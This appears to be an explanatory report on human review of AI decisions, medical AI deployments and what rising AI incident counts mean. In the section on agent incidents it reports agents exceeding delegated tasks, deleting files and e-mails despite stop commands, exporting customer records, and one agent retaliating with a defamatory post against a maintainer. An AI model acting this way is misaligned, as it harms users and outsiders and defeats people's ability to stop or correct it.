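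The ruling does not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, subject to safeguards. The court left it to the German judges to decide whether national law provided a valid authorisation.

The legal test depends on how heavily people rely on a score, while the execution probability depends on what they do when the score is wrong. A lender who always follows an accurate score may let through few errors, but the score still counts as a decision under the ruling. A lender who overrules scores at random relies on them less but doesn't catch more of their errors.

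### When review works

People do catch AI errors, and several experiments have found conditions that help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer with less skill than the system may therefore add errors by overruling it, as the inattentive reviewer in the first table did 47 times.

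Incentives also affect how carefully people check. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than the others. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have this effect. An employer that ranks reviewers by the number of cases they clear is encouraging them to approve cases without checking.

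Changing when people see an AI's suggestion can also help them reject wrong ones. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested 199 people on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received a suggestion and an explanation at once, though they still followed some. They also liked the arrangement less, so a company that adopts it may face pressure from staff to drop it.

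A reviewer needs information at least as much as attention. A lawyer can look up a citation and an engineer can test a change, but a doctor who sees only two codes cannot discover that a patient's symptoms justified a test. The independent reviewer who overturned van Terheyden's denial had his medical record. Information alone was not enough, though, because the Cigna doctor who upheld the denial on appeal had also seen his records.

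Careful review takes time that a high-volume system may not allow. If Cigna's doctors had spent four minutes on each of the 300,000 denials, the work would have taken 20,000 hours instead of about 100, or two months of full-time work for roughly 60 doctors. Before PxDx, Cigna had often paid cheap claims without reviewing them because a review cost more than the claim, but then the company bore the cost of any mistake instead of the patient.

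## Medical AI that alerts, diagnoses, prescribes and doses

When doctors lack the time to check every output of a medical AI system, a health service can restrict what the system may do and have someone retest the patient before an error causes lasting harm. Hospital alerts, eye tests, prescription services and insulin pumps, listed roughly from least to most autonomous, rely on these two methods to different degrees.

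### A sepsis alert that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. Epic, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from test results, medication and other data. When the estimated risk passes a threshold, staff receive an alert and decide what to do.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the first version's alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

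| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The Epic sepsis model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites both figures as a reason to test the model in more hospitals.

When the model misses a case, nurses still measure the patient's temperature and blood pressure, and a doctor can order antibiotics without an alert. The miss does harm if the staff also overlook the infection or take the lack of an alert as reassurance. They may have only hours to notice, and late antibiotics can't always save an organ that has begun to fail.

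Many correct alerts also add little, because staff have already acted. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all patients with sepsis.

The second version ranks patients better. A common measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the first version scored 0.63 in Michigan. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version, across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems.

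However, the result depends on what researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when counting each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when counting each prediction separately. Nurses have to respond to alerts one at a time, and only about one in 25 alerts was right. If each check takes five minutes, staff spend two hours on false alarms for every true one. A hospital can silence repeated alerts to save this time, but it may then silence a correct one.

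### An eye test without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software now called LumineticsCore, to detect the condition without a specialist. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy.

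*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. The trial compared the system's results with specialist readings of detailed photographs and retinal scans. The system detected 87.2% of people with more than mild retinopathy (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (specificity). It could produce a result for 96.1% of participants. The target sensitivity was 85%, but the confidence interval was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be slightly below the target.

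About 24% of the trial's participants had more than mild disease. Among 1,000 similar patients with usable images, the system would correctly refer about 208 to a specialist and wrongly clear about 30 who also needed to go. It would also refer about 71 who did not. For most of them, the harm would be a wasted appointment and some worry.

The clinic is unlikely to notice when the system wrongly clears a patient, because early retinopathy usually has no symptoms and the clinic uses the system because it has no eye specialist. The next chance to catch the error is the annual eye examination, which leading medical societies recommend, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. Retinopathy usually takes years to threaten sight, so many patients can still get effective treatment a year later. A patient whose disease is already advanced may lose vision before then, and treatment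 often cannot restore it.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. A patient proves their identity, photographs the medicine's label and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. It then either approves another 30, 60 or 90 days of treatment or passes the request to a physician.

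The system may not start a new drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes a list of about 190 drugs that excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The list does include chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, even though the memorandum proposes that patients taking it have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.

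The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) reduces physician review in three phases. The parties signed it in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
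| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The pilot runs in advisory mode in the first phase and in autonomous mode from the second. A review in the second phase can't prevent an error from taking effect, but a physician may still reach patients before they have taken many of the pills. In the third phase, at least nine in ten errors would never reach a physician unless a patient, a pharmacist or the system itself flagged a problem.

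The early phases are also too small to rule out rare errors. If one patient in 1,000 received a dangerous renewal, there would be a 78% chance that none of the first 250 patients did, and a 29% chance that none of the first 1,250 did. Over the next 100,000 patients, the same rate would produce about 100 dangerous renewals.

Suppose a hospital stops a patient's blood thinner after a bleed, but the patient forgets to mention this and the pharmacy records still list the old prescription as active. The system could renew the drug for 90 days. A pharmacist might notice, because the agreement requires Doctronic to label its renewals as AI-generated, and the patient might remember when collecting the pills. Otherwise, the error could last until the next renewal or until the patient bleeds again. Stopping the drug is easy, but it would not reverse the damage from a stroke caused by bleeding in the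 brain.

#### Results and criticism

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. When the system escalated a case instead, physicians considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

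A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure probably overstates the system's accuracy, because the second review could only raise it. Nobody rechecked renewals that the first physician might have approved by mistake. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on information that its AI had collected, so they could not easily discover anything it had failed to ask about. The state has begun an independent review.

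About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July. The results therefore apply to the system with physician review, although its developers intend it to work without that review.

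In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot, which the board had learned about only after the launch. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because physicians were reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later ones.

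The state responded to some of the clinical concerns. In May, its AI office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners. By November the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

#### Who is liable

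The agreement lets injured patients sue Doctronic, but it protects the physician named on a renewal from certain state disciplinary action. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for the pilot's renewals.

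Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but that helps a patient only if a court finds the company responsible. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet settled the question. By contrast, IDx-DR's maker accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

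### Insulin calculators and automatic pumps

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin every day, and either too much or too little can kill them. A dose calculator uses their blood sugar and the carbohydrates in a meal to recommend an amount, and they decide whether to inject it. An automated system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump, although most systems still require users to enter their meals.

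Advice on insulin doses can improve blood sugar control. *Use of an Insulin Bolus Advisor Improves Glycemic Control* (Ziegler et al., 2013) reports a trial of a dose calculator in 218 people whose blood sugar was poorly controlled. After six months, 56% of those with the calculator had clearly lowered their long-term blood sugar, compared with 34% of those without it.

Not all calculators are this reliable. In *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, Huckvale and colleagues (2015) examined 46 apps and found that 31 could recommend an inappropriate dose. Most did not check whether the numbers a user typed were plausible. If someone needs one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate and types 600 grams instead of 60, an app without this check recommends 60 units instead of 6. An experienced user would probably notice the mistake, but a relative looking after a child might not.

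Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested automated insulin delivery in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. All 168 participants had a sensor and a pump, but only 112 had a system that adjusted the dose automatically.

| | Time in target range before | Time in target range during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Automated delivery | 61% | 71% |
| Sensor and pump without it | 59% | 59% |

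The adjusted difference of 11 percentage points amounts to about 2.6 more hours a day in the target range. Nobody in either group had an episode of seriously low blood sugar. One person using automated delivery developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid that occurs when the body has too little insulin. This trial and the calculator trial enrolled different people, so their results can't show how much of the benefit comes from removing the need for the user's approval.

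If the glucose sensor in an automated insulin system reads too high, the pump may deliver too much insulin, and the user's blood sugar can become dangerously low within an hour or two. The insulin can't be removed, but the user can eat sugar to counteract it, and the system can reduce later doses once it gets a correct reading. If the sensor keeps reading too high, the system will keep delivering too much insulin and its alarm may not sound. The user then has to notice the symptoms or check with a finger-prick test, which is unlikely while they are asleep.

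#### A phone app that shut down pumps

In February 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of an iPhone app for its t:slim X2 pump, which can deliver insulin automatically. A fault made the app communicate with the pump too often over Bluetooth, which drained the pump's battery. Some pumps shut down earlier than their users expected and stopped delivering insulin, even though the dosing algorithm had not chosen a wrong dose.

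Medical Device Network reports that the recall covered 85,863 devices and that the FDA had recorded 224 injuries and no deaths by 15 April. That is about one injury report for every 380 devices. A user who noticed in time could recharge the pump or inject insulin by hand, but someone asleep could go hours without insulin.

Tandem told customers in March to update the app, but in August it warned them that some batteries were still draining after the update, according to the FDA. It released another version that month, and in October it told users to delete and reinstall the app, the FDA's recall database shows. One software change had put many people at risk at once, as can happen with a fleet of driverless cars, and fixing it took almost eight months.

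### Limiting harm through narrow scope and repeat tests

IDx-DR can refer a patient or clear them until the next test, so the direct result of an error is an unnecessary appointment or a delay. Doctronic's system renews drugs that patients have already taken, which makes an unexpected allergy or a very wrong dose less likely than with a new prescription. In October 2026 Utah began another pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI can prescribe new treatments, but only eight acne medicines that patients apply to the skin. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a wrong choice will usually do little harm even though no doctor wrote the prescription.

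Repeat testing limits how long an error lasts. If a patient has a test every *T* months and each test has a chance *d* of detecting the disease, the average wait after a missed case is:

**average wait = *T* / *d***

For an eye test that detects 87.2% of cases, the average wait for detection is 13.8 months if the patient attends every year and 27.5 months if they attend every two years. The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but the same software may misread the same eye again. The wait is then longer, unless the disease becomes easier to detect as it worsens.

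How often to test depends on how quickly the harm becomes permanent. A yearly check is reasonable for most eye disease but useless for sepsis, while an insulin system needs new readings every few minutes. Renewing a drug for 30 days instead of 90 brings the next check two months sooner, but the patient has to request more renewals.

Narrow scope also has risks. IDx-DR does not look for glaucoma, so a patient it clears may skip a full eye examination that would have found the disease. A vendor may also broaden the scope later. Mello has warned of this "scope creep" in Utah, where Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs to its list and says it can tune the system to approve more renewals. Each change could increase the harm from an error, so the earlier safety results would no longer be enough to justify the same level of review.

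### The care patients would otherwise get

Medical AI should be compared with what would happen without it, just as driverless cars should be compared with human drivers. Many patients would not otherwise see an attentive specialist with complete records, and some would get no care at all.

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered young people with diabetes either an automated eye test during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye care provider. Within six months, everyone offered the automated test had completed an eye exam, compared with only 22% of those offered a referral. Of those whose automated test was abnormal, 64% then saw an eye care provider.

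The next table applies these percentages to 100 patients who all have retinopathy. It uses the sensitivity from the IDx-DR trial and assumes that eye care providers miss no cases.

| | Automated test | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 100 | 22 |
| Disease detected | 87 | 22 |
| Seen by an eye care provider | 56 | 22 |

The automated test misses 13 patients whom a perfect examiner would have caught, but it gets more than twice as many patients into care. This advantage would disappear if nearly everyone attended their referral, so a clinic with good attendance has less reason to accept the test's errors.

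By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. If one of them runs out of blood pressure tablets, the alternative to an AI renewal may be to stop treatment. The state's memorandum adds that clinicians often approve refill requests with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval. But it acknowledges that a local pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face. It also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed. That figure doesn't measure the pilot's likely benefit, because many people stop for reasons other than difficulty getting a renewal.

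### When trial patients differ from patients in use

A system that does well in a trial may do worse elsewhere. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first sepsis model, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. The second version's results also varied considerably between health systems, so the multicentre study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

The eye trial gave its camera operators standard training and enrolled only adults, whereas Wolf and colleagues tested people aged 8 to 21. Clinic conditions also affect how well these systems work. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) examined a different system, from Google, in Thai clinics. The system rejected 21% of the images, partly because of poor lighting. Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing,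 but the patient may then have to travel to a specialist, which removes much of the benefit of a local test.

Trial results can also hold up in everyday use. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) followed more than 9,000 users of the automated insulin system that Brown and colleagues had tested. Their typical time in the target range rose from about 64% to 74%, close to the gain in the trial. The study had no comparison group and included only people who kept using the system and uploaded their data, so it may have missed people for whom the system worked badly.

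Utah does not yet know how people who choose an AI renewal differ from other patients. They may be healthier and more comfortable with technology than average, or they may have gone without a doctor for years. In the second case, the pilot could benefit them more, but they would also be more likely to have a new illness that no doctor has recorded.

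## Whether rising incident counts mean worse models or riskier uses

The number of reported AI incidents has risen steeply. Models may be making more errors, but people may also be using AI more, letting it do more without approval, or reporting more of what goes wrong. Similarly, a medical system's safety record can change when different patients start using it, even if the model stays the same.

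### The latest counts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022. These figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose editors review submissions, mostly news reports. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically searches news in many languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month, about eleven times the database's monthly average for 2025. Both series rise sharply, but the wide gap between them means the totals depend heavily on how each project searches.

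The total for a given year also tends to rise over time, because editors often add incidents long after they happen. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025 in the same database, 16 fewer than Stanford HAI.

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, publishes a list of additions every three months, titled *AI Incident Roundup*. The list for August to October 2025 has 101 additions (Atherton, 2025), and the list for November 2025 to January 2026 has 108 (Atherton, 2026). The numbering implies another 109 for February to April 2026. The August 2026 edition lists 148 for May to July.

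Part of that jump comes from what the database's editors chose to research. Reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. Atherton therefore warns readers not to treat such clusters of entries as measures of how often harm occurred. Of the first 122 entries in the batch, only 41 have an incident date in May, June or July 2026. Another 37 date from 2025, and one concerns an arrest in 2021.

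Many entries don't involve an AI error. Cybernews attributed 179 of its 346 incidents to deepfakes. In the summer 2026 batch, 64 of the 148 entries concern scams, political manipulation or sexual images, and only 11 fall into the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. A model that makes a convincing fake video for a fraudster has done what its user asked. Better models can therefore increase this part of the count, and Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, notes that deepfake incidents increased as the technology became better and easier to use.

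### What can raise a count

The number of incidents in a database is a product of three quantities:

**reported incidents = tasks × incidents per task × share of incidents reported**

At least five changes can raise it, and only one of them means that the model has become less reliable.

| Change | Example | What it raises |
|---|---|---|
| More use | A product gains a million customers | Tasks |
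| A shift to autonomous mode | A code assistant gets permission to run commands | Incidents per task |
| Harder tasks | Users who asked for drafts now ask for finished software | Incidents per task |
| A higher error rate | An update makes more mistakes on the same tasks | Incidents per task |
| More reporting | A newspaper assigns a reporter to cover chatbots | Share of incidents reported |

The database's count rose from 233 to 362, a factor of 1.55. Suppose the number of tasks grew by 50% and the share of incidents reported rose from 10% to 12%. Those two changes alone would multiply the count by 1.8, so incidents per task must have fallen by about 14%. If tasks instead grew by only 20% and reporting did not change, incidents per task must have risen by about 30%. The database does not record how many tasks AI systems handled, so its figures are consistent with either a fall or a rise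 in incidents per task.

Changes in reporting are hard to rule out as a cause of the rise in incident counts. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. Journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of those to the database. Stanford HAI adds that the coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. OECD (2025) observes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. That proportion is no better than the count as a measure of risk per task, because it also falls when newspapers publish more articles on other AI topics, such as AI companies' share prices.

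Reporting rates may also differ between advisory and autonomous systems. When an engineer follows bad advice from a chat assistant, the company may record a human error. When an agent deletes a database, its action appears in the logs, and the story is more likely to make the news. Suppose each mode causes 100 equally harmful incidents, but the press reports 5% of the advisory ones and 20% of the autonomous ones. An incident database built from press reports would then contain 5 advisory incidents and 20 autonomous ones. A move from advice to autonomous action would raise the count even if it caused no additional incidents.

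Surveys can count incidents without relying on press coverage, but they miss those that companies don't notice. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among the organisations reporting incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Heavier use of AI by the same kinds of organisations could explain this shift, but so could better monitoring.

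A count also gives a minor embarrassment the same weight as a death, and researchers have trouble correcting for this. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers used database reports to rate the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Incomplete reports probably contributed to the low agreement. Inconsistent ratings could easily produce a modest trend in average severity.

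### Twelve kinds of failure in 695 incidents

Incident counts would be more useful if each record included how much the system had done on its own. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University added this information to incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, which together held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026.

The researchers searched these for 98 agent products, for the repositories' own "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 candidates against the original news reports and kept 695. They rejected 135 because the subject was not an agent by their definition, 52 because no failure or harm had occurred, and 68 because the harm had not arisen between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

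A check of 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of the relevant ones. The two repositories also overlap very little. In a comparison of 36 records with "agent" in the title, only six incidents appeared in both, so a third repository would probably contain many more that neither has.

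Two of the researchers then read 200 incidents, described what had gone wrong between the agent and the people around it, and grouped similar descriptions. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, they had 12 failure modes. They also sorted all 695 incidents by the agent's autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the agent took the lead and the user delegated, approved or observed. When the two researchers coded 139 incidents independently, their agreement score was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes.

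Every failure mode occurred in both bands. An incident could have several, so the columns add up to more than the number of incidents.

| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People did not know they were dealing with an AI, or what its role was | 63 | 25 |
| People could not tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| People could not see what the agent was doing | 19 | 19 |
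| People could not easily pause or restrict the agent | 45 | 36 |
| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had further effects | 114 | 38 |
| People saw the problem too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 |
| People could not undo or remedy the harm | 22 | 20 |
| The agent's behaviour drifted over time | 43 | 13 |
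| Old permissions carried over into new activities | 16 | 28 |
| People became unhealthily dependent on the agent | 49 | 5 |

#### What changed with autonomy

The same failure mode took different forms in the two bands. At low autonomy, people usually did not see one action, as when an Amazon Alexa speaker recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. At high autonomy, they could lose track of a whole series of actions. A user who asked Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

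The time available to intervene also changed. When Apple's software sent a notification giving the result of a darts final that had not yet been played, nobody could have stopped it between generation and delivery. An agent works in several steps, so someone could possibly interrupt it, but in the high-autonomy cases the chance to do so had usually passed. At a financial services firm, an agent followed a request that looked like routine administration and exported 45,000 customer records. The firm had no approval step before the export and logged it only after the data had left.

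Even a user who is watching an agent may be unable to stop it in time. A director of alignment at Meta saw an OpenClaw agent start deleting her e-mails in bulk, but her commands to stop had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200.

The problem to repair was usually a statement at low autonomy and an agent's action at high autonomy. In one low-autonomy case, Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the false result returned three days after its removal.

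The people harmed were also more often outsiders. A volunteer who maintained a software project rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. He had never asked the agent to do anything. Advice can harm outsiders too, since the journalist whom Copilot defamed had not necessarily used it, but an agent can harm them without a user repeating or acting on its output.

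#### Why the counts are not frequencies

Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about how often these failures occur in practice. The 453 low-autonomy incidents don't show that advice is more dangerous, because the study doesn't count how many tasks people gave AI systems at each level of autonomy. If people gave them ten low-autonomy tasks for every high-autonomy one, the incident rate per task would be about five times higher at high autonomy. If they gave them equal numbers of each, the high-autonomy rate would be about half the low-autonomy rate. Both calculations assume that the press reports the same share of incidents at each level.

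The difference between 6 and 54 late interventions is consistent with agents finishing before anyone reacts, but it may also reflect journalists choosing stories because nobody could stop the agent. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

The result that all 12 modes occur in both bands is weaker than it sounds. The researchers developed the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents, and they acknowledge that a different collection might have produced different ones. The low band also includes some autonomous actions, such as the Alexa recording, which the device sent without anyone's approval.

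### Splitting a change into rates and mix

A company that knows how many tasks and incidents it had in each mode can separate the effect of changes in its systems' safety from the effect of a shift between modes. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa set out the standard method in *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955). Demographers need it because a country's overall death rate can rise as its population gets older, for example, even if death rates fall at every age.

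In this invented example, a company's AI systems handle one million tasks in each of two periods.

| | Advisory tasks | Incidents per 10,000 | Autonomous tasks | Incidents per 10,000 | Total incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 900,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 10 | 90 + 100 = 190 |
| Period 2 | 400,000 | 0.5 | 600,000 | 5 | 20 + 300 = 320 |

The incident rate halves in each mode, but total incidents rise by 68% because the company has moved half a million tasks into the mode with the higher rate. The overall rate rises from 1.9 to 3.2 incidents per 10,000 tasks.

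Kitagawa's method divides this change into two parts. For each mode:

**rate effect = average share of tasks × change in rate**

**mix effect = average rate × change in share of tasks**

Each average is the mean of the values for the two periods. For advisory mode, the average share is (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65 and the average rate is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

| | Average share | Change in rate | Rate effect | Average rate | Change in share | Mix effect |
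|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 0.65 | −0.5 | −0.325 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Autonomous | 0.35 | −5 | −1.75 | 7.5 | +0.5 | +3.75 |
| Total | | | −2.075 | | | +3.375 |

Over a million tasks, the lower rates account for about 208 fewer incidents and the shift towards autonomous mode for about 338 more. The net effect is an increase of about 130 incidents, or 1.3 per 10,000 tasks.

The method uses averages because the result would otherwise depend on which change comes first. If the rates fall before the mix changes, the overall rate drops from 1.9 to 0.95 and then rises to 3.2, so the rate effect is −0.95 and the mix effect is +2.25. If the mix changes first, the overall rate rises to 6.4 and then falls to 3.2, so the mix effect is +4.5 and the rate effect is −3.2. Kitagawa's figures are halfway between these two results. When both changes are large, as they are here, an analyst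 should also give the range.

The decomposition applies to the incident rate, so it doesn't account for growth in use. If the company had also run twice as many tasks in the second period, it would have had 640 incidents at the same rate of 3.2 per 10,000 tasks.

The company is still responsible for the incidents caused by the change in mix, because it chose how to deploy the system. With the new rates and the old mix, it would have had 95 incidents instead of 320, so that choice accounts for 225 of them. Those extra incidents might be acceptable if the autonomous tasks brought large benefits, or if people doing the same work would have caused more harm, but the decomposition doesn't measure either.

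### The same figures with an unchanged model

The rate within one mode depends on which tasks the company assigns to it as well as on the model, so the rate effect does not necessarily mean the model improved. In the next table, the totals are the same but the model does not change. The table divides the million tasks into three groups by risk and gives the incidents per 10,000 tasks.

| Tasks | Number | Period 1 | Period 2 |
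|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 400,000 | Advisory, 0.5 | Advisory, 0.5 |
| Medium risk | 500,000 | Advisory, 1.4 | Autonomous, 4 |
| High risk | 100,000 | Autonomous, 10 | Autonomous, 10 |

The company had 20 + 70 + 100 = 190 incidents in the first period and 20 + 200 + 100 = 320 in the second. No task became safer, but the average rate halved in both modes because advisory mode lost its riskier tasks and autonomous mode gained tasks safer than those it already had.

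Kitagawa's method, applied to the two modes alone, would still give a rate effect of −2.075. Incidents rose because the company stopped requiring approval for 500,000 medium-risk tasks, which raised the incidents from those tasks from 70 to 200. An analyst who also recorded the risk group would see this, because only the middle row changes.

The rate within a mode can also fall because a company adds backups, narrows permissions or hires better reviewers, or rise because reviewers get bored and pay less attention. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the level of automation may change the failure rate too. An incident rate therefore reflects all these influences as well as the model's reliability.

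### Better comparisons

A company can isolate the effect of letting a model act instead of advise by giving the same model the same kinds of tasks in both modes. Wang and colleagues propose tests of this sort, which would keep the model and the task fixed, vary the deployment, and record whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure. Assigning tasks to the two modes at random would also keep easy tasks from being concentrated in one of them.

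Incidents are so rare that such an experiment can need many tasks. To distinguish a rate of 1 incident per 10,000 tasks from a rate of 10 per 10,000, a company would need about 11,000 tasks in each mode for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. To distinguish 1 per 10,000 from 0.5 per 10,000, it would need about 470,000 in each mode. A test with simulated accounts can use far fewer tasks, because researchers can plant errors and observe how many take effect.

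To isolate the effect of a new model, the company should change only the model and keep the permissions, tools, instructions and reviewers the same. Running the old and new models side by side for the same few weeks is better than comparing this year with last year, since customers' requests may change between years. Users may still trust the new model more and check it less. The company should measure that effect of introducing the model separately from the model's errors.

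Fixed tests, in which every model attempts the same tasks, can help explain why incident rates change. If test errors fall while incidents per task rise, the likely causes are riskier tasks, more autonomy, more reporting or a test that no longer resembles real use. If both rise, a less reliable model is a more plausible explanation. If test errors rise while incidents per task fall, better safeguards may be keeping a worse model's errors from causing incidents, and the company could see more incidents when one of those safeguards fails.

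Even results from a fixed test can be misleading if the set of models changes. The software company Vectara ranks language models by how often they add false information when they summarise documents. Stanford HAI reports rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for the top 15 models, compared with 1.3% to 2.9% for the top models a year earlier. The two rankings covered different models, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that models got worse. Safety and fairness are also harder to compare across developers than ability, because few developers publish results for the same tests. Of seven popular models in Stanford HAI's comparison, only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results for more than two of the nine responsible AI benchmarks.

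### What incident reports would need to record

The two repositories that Wang and colleagues used do not record how autonomously the system was running. The researchers name four other missing facts: how many actions the system took after the last human input, whether there was an approval step, whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the harm. With these facts, an analyst could estimate whether an incident happened because nobody could intervene or because somebody approved the error.

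To help separate worse models from riskier uses, each incident report should also give the model's version, its tools and permissions, the kind of task, the size of the loss, and whether the incident occurred in ordinary use or during a test. It should give the dates of both the event and the report, so that a burst of research into old cases isn't mistaken for a rise in new harm.

Incident reports cannot supply the denominator for an incident rate, because it includes the tasks in which nothing went wrong. Companies would have to publish how many tasks of each kind their systems handled in each mode. Anthropic's sample of tool calls shows that a provider can estimate some of this from its own records. Even a legal duty to report incidents does not guarantee that a rate can be calculated. The US rules on crash reports, for example, do not require mileage.

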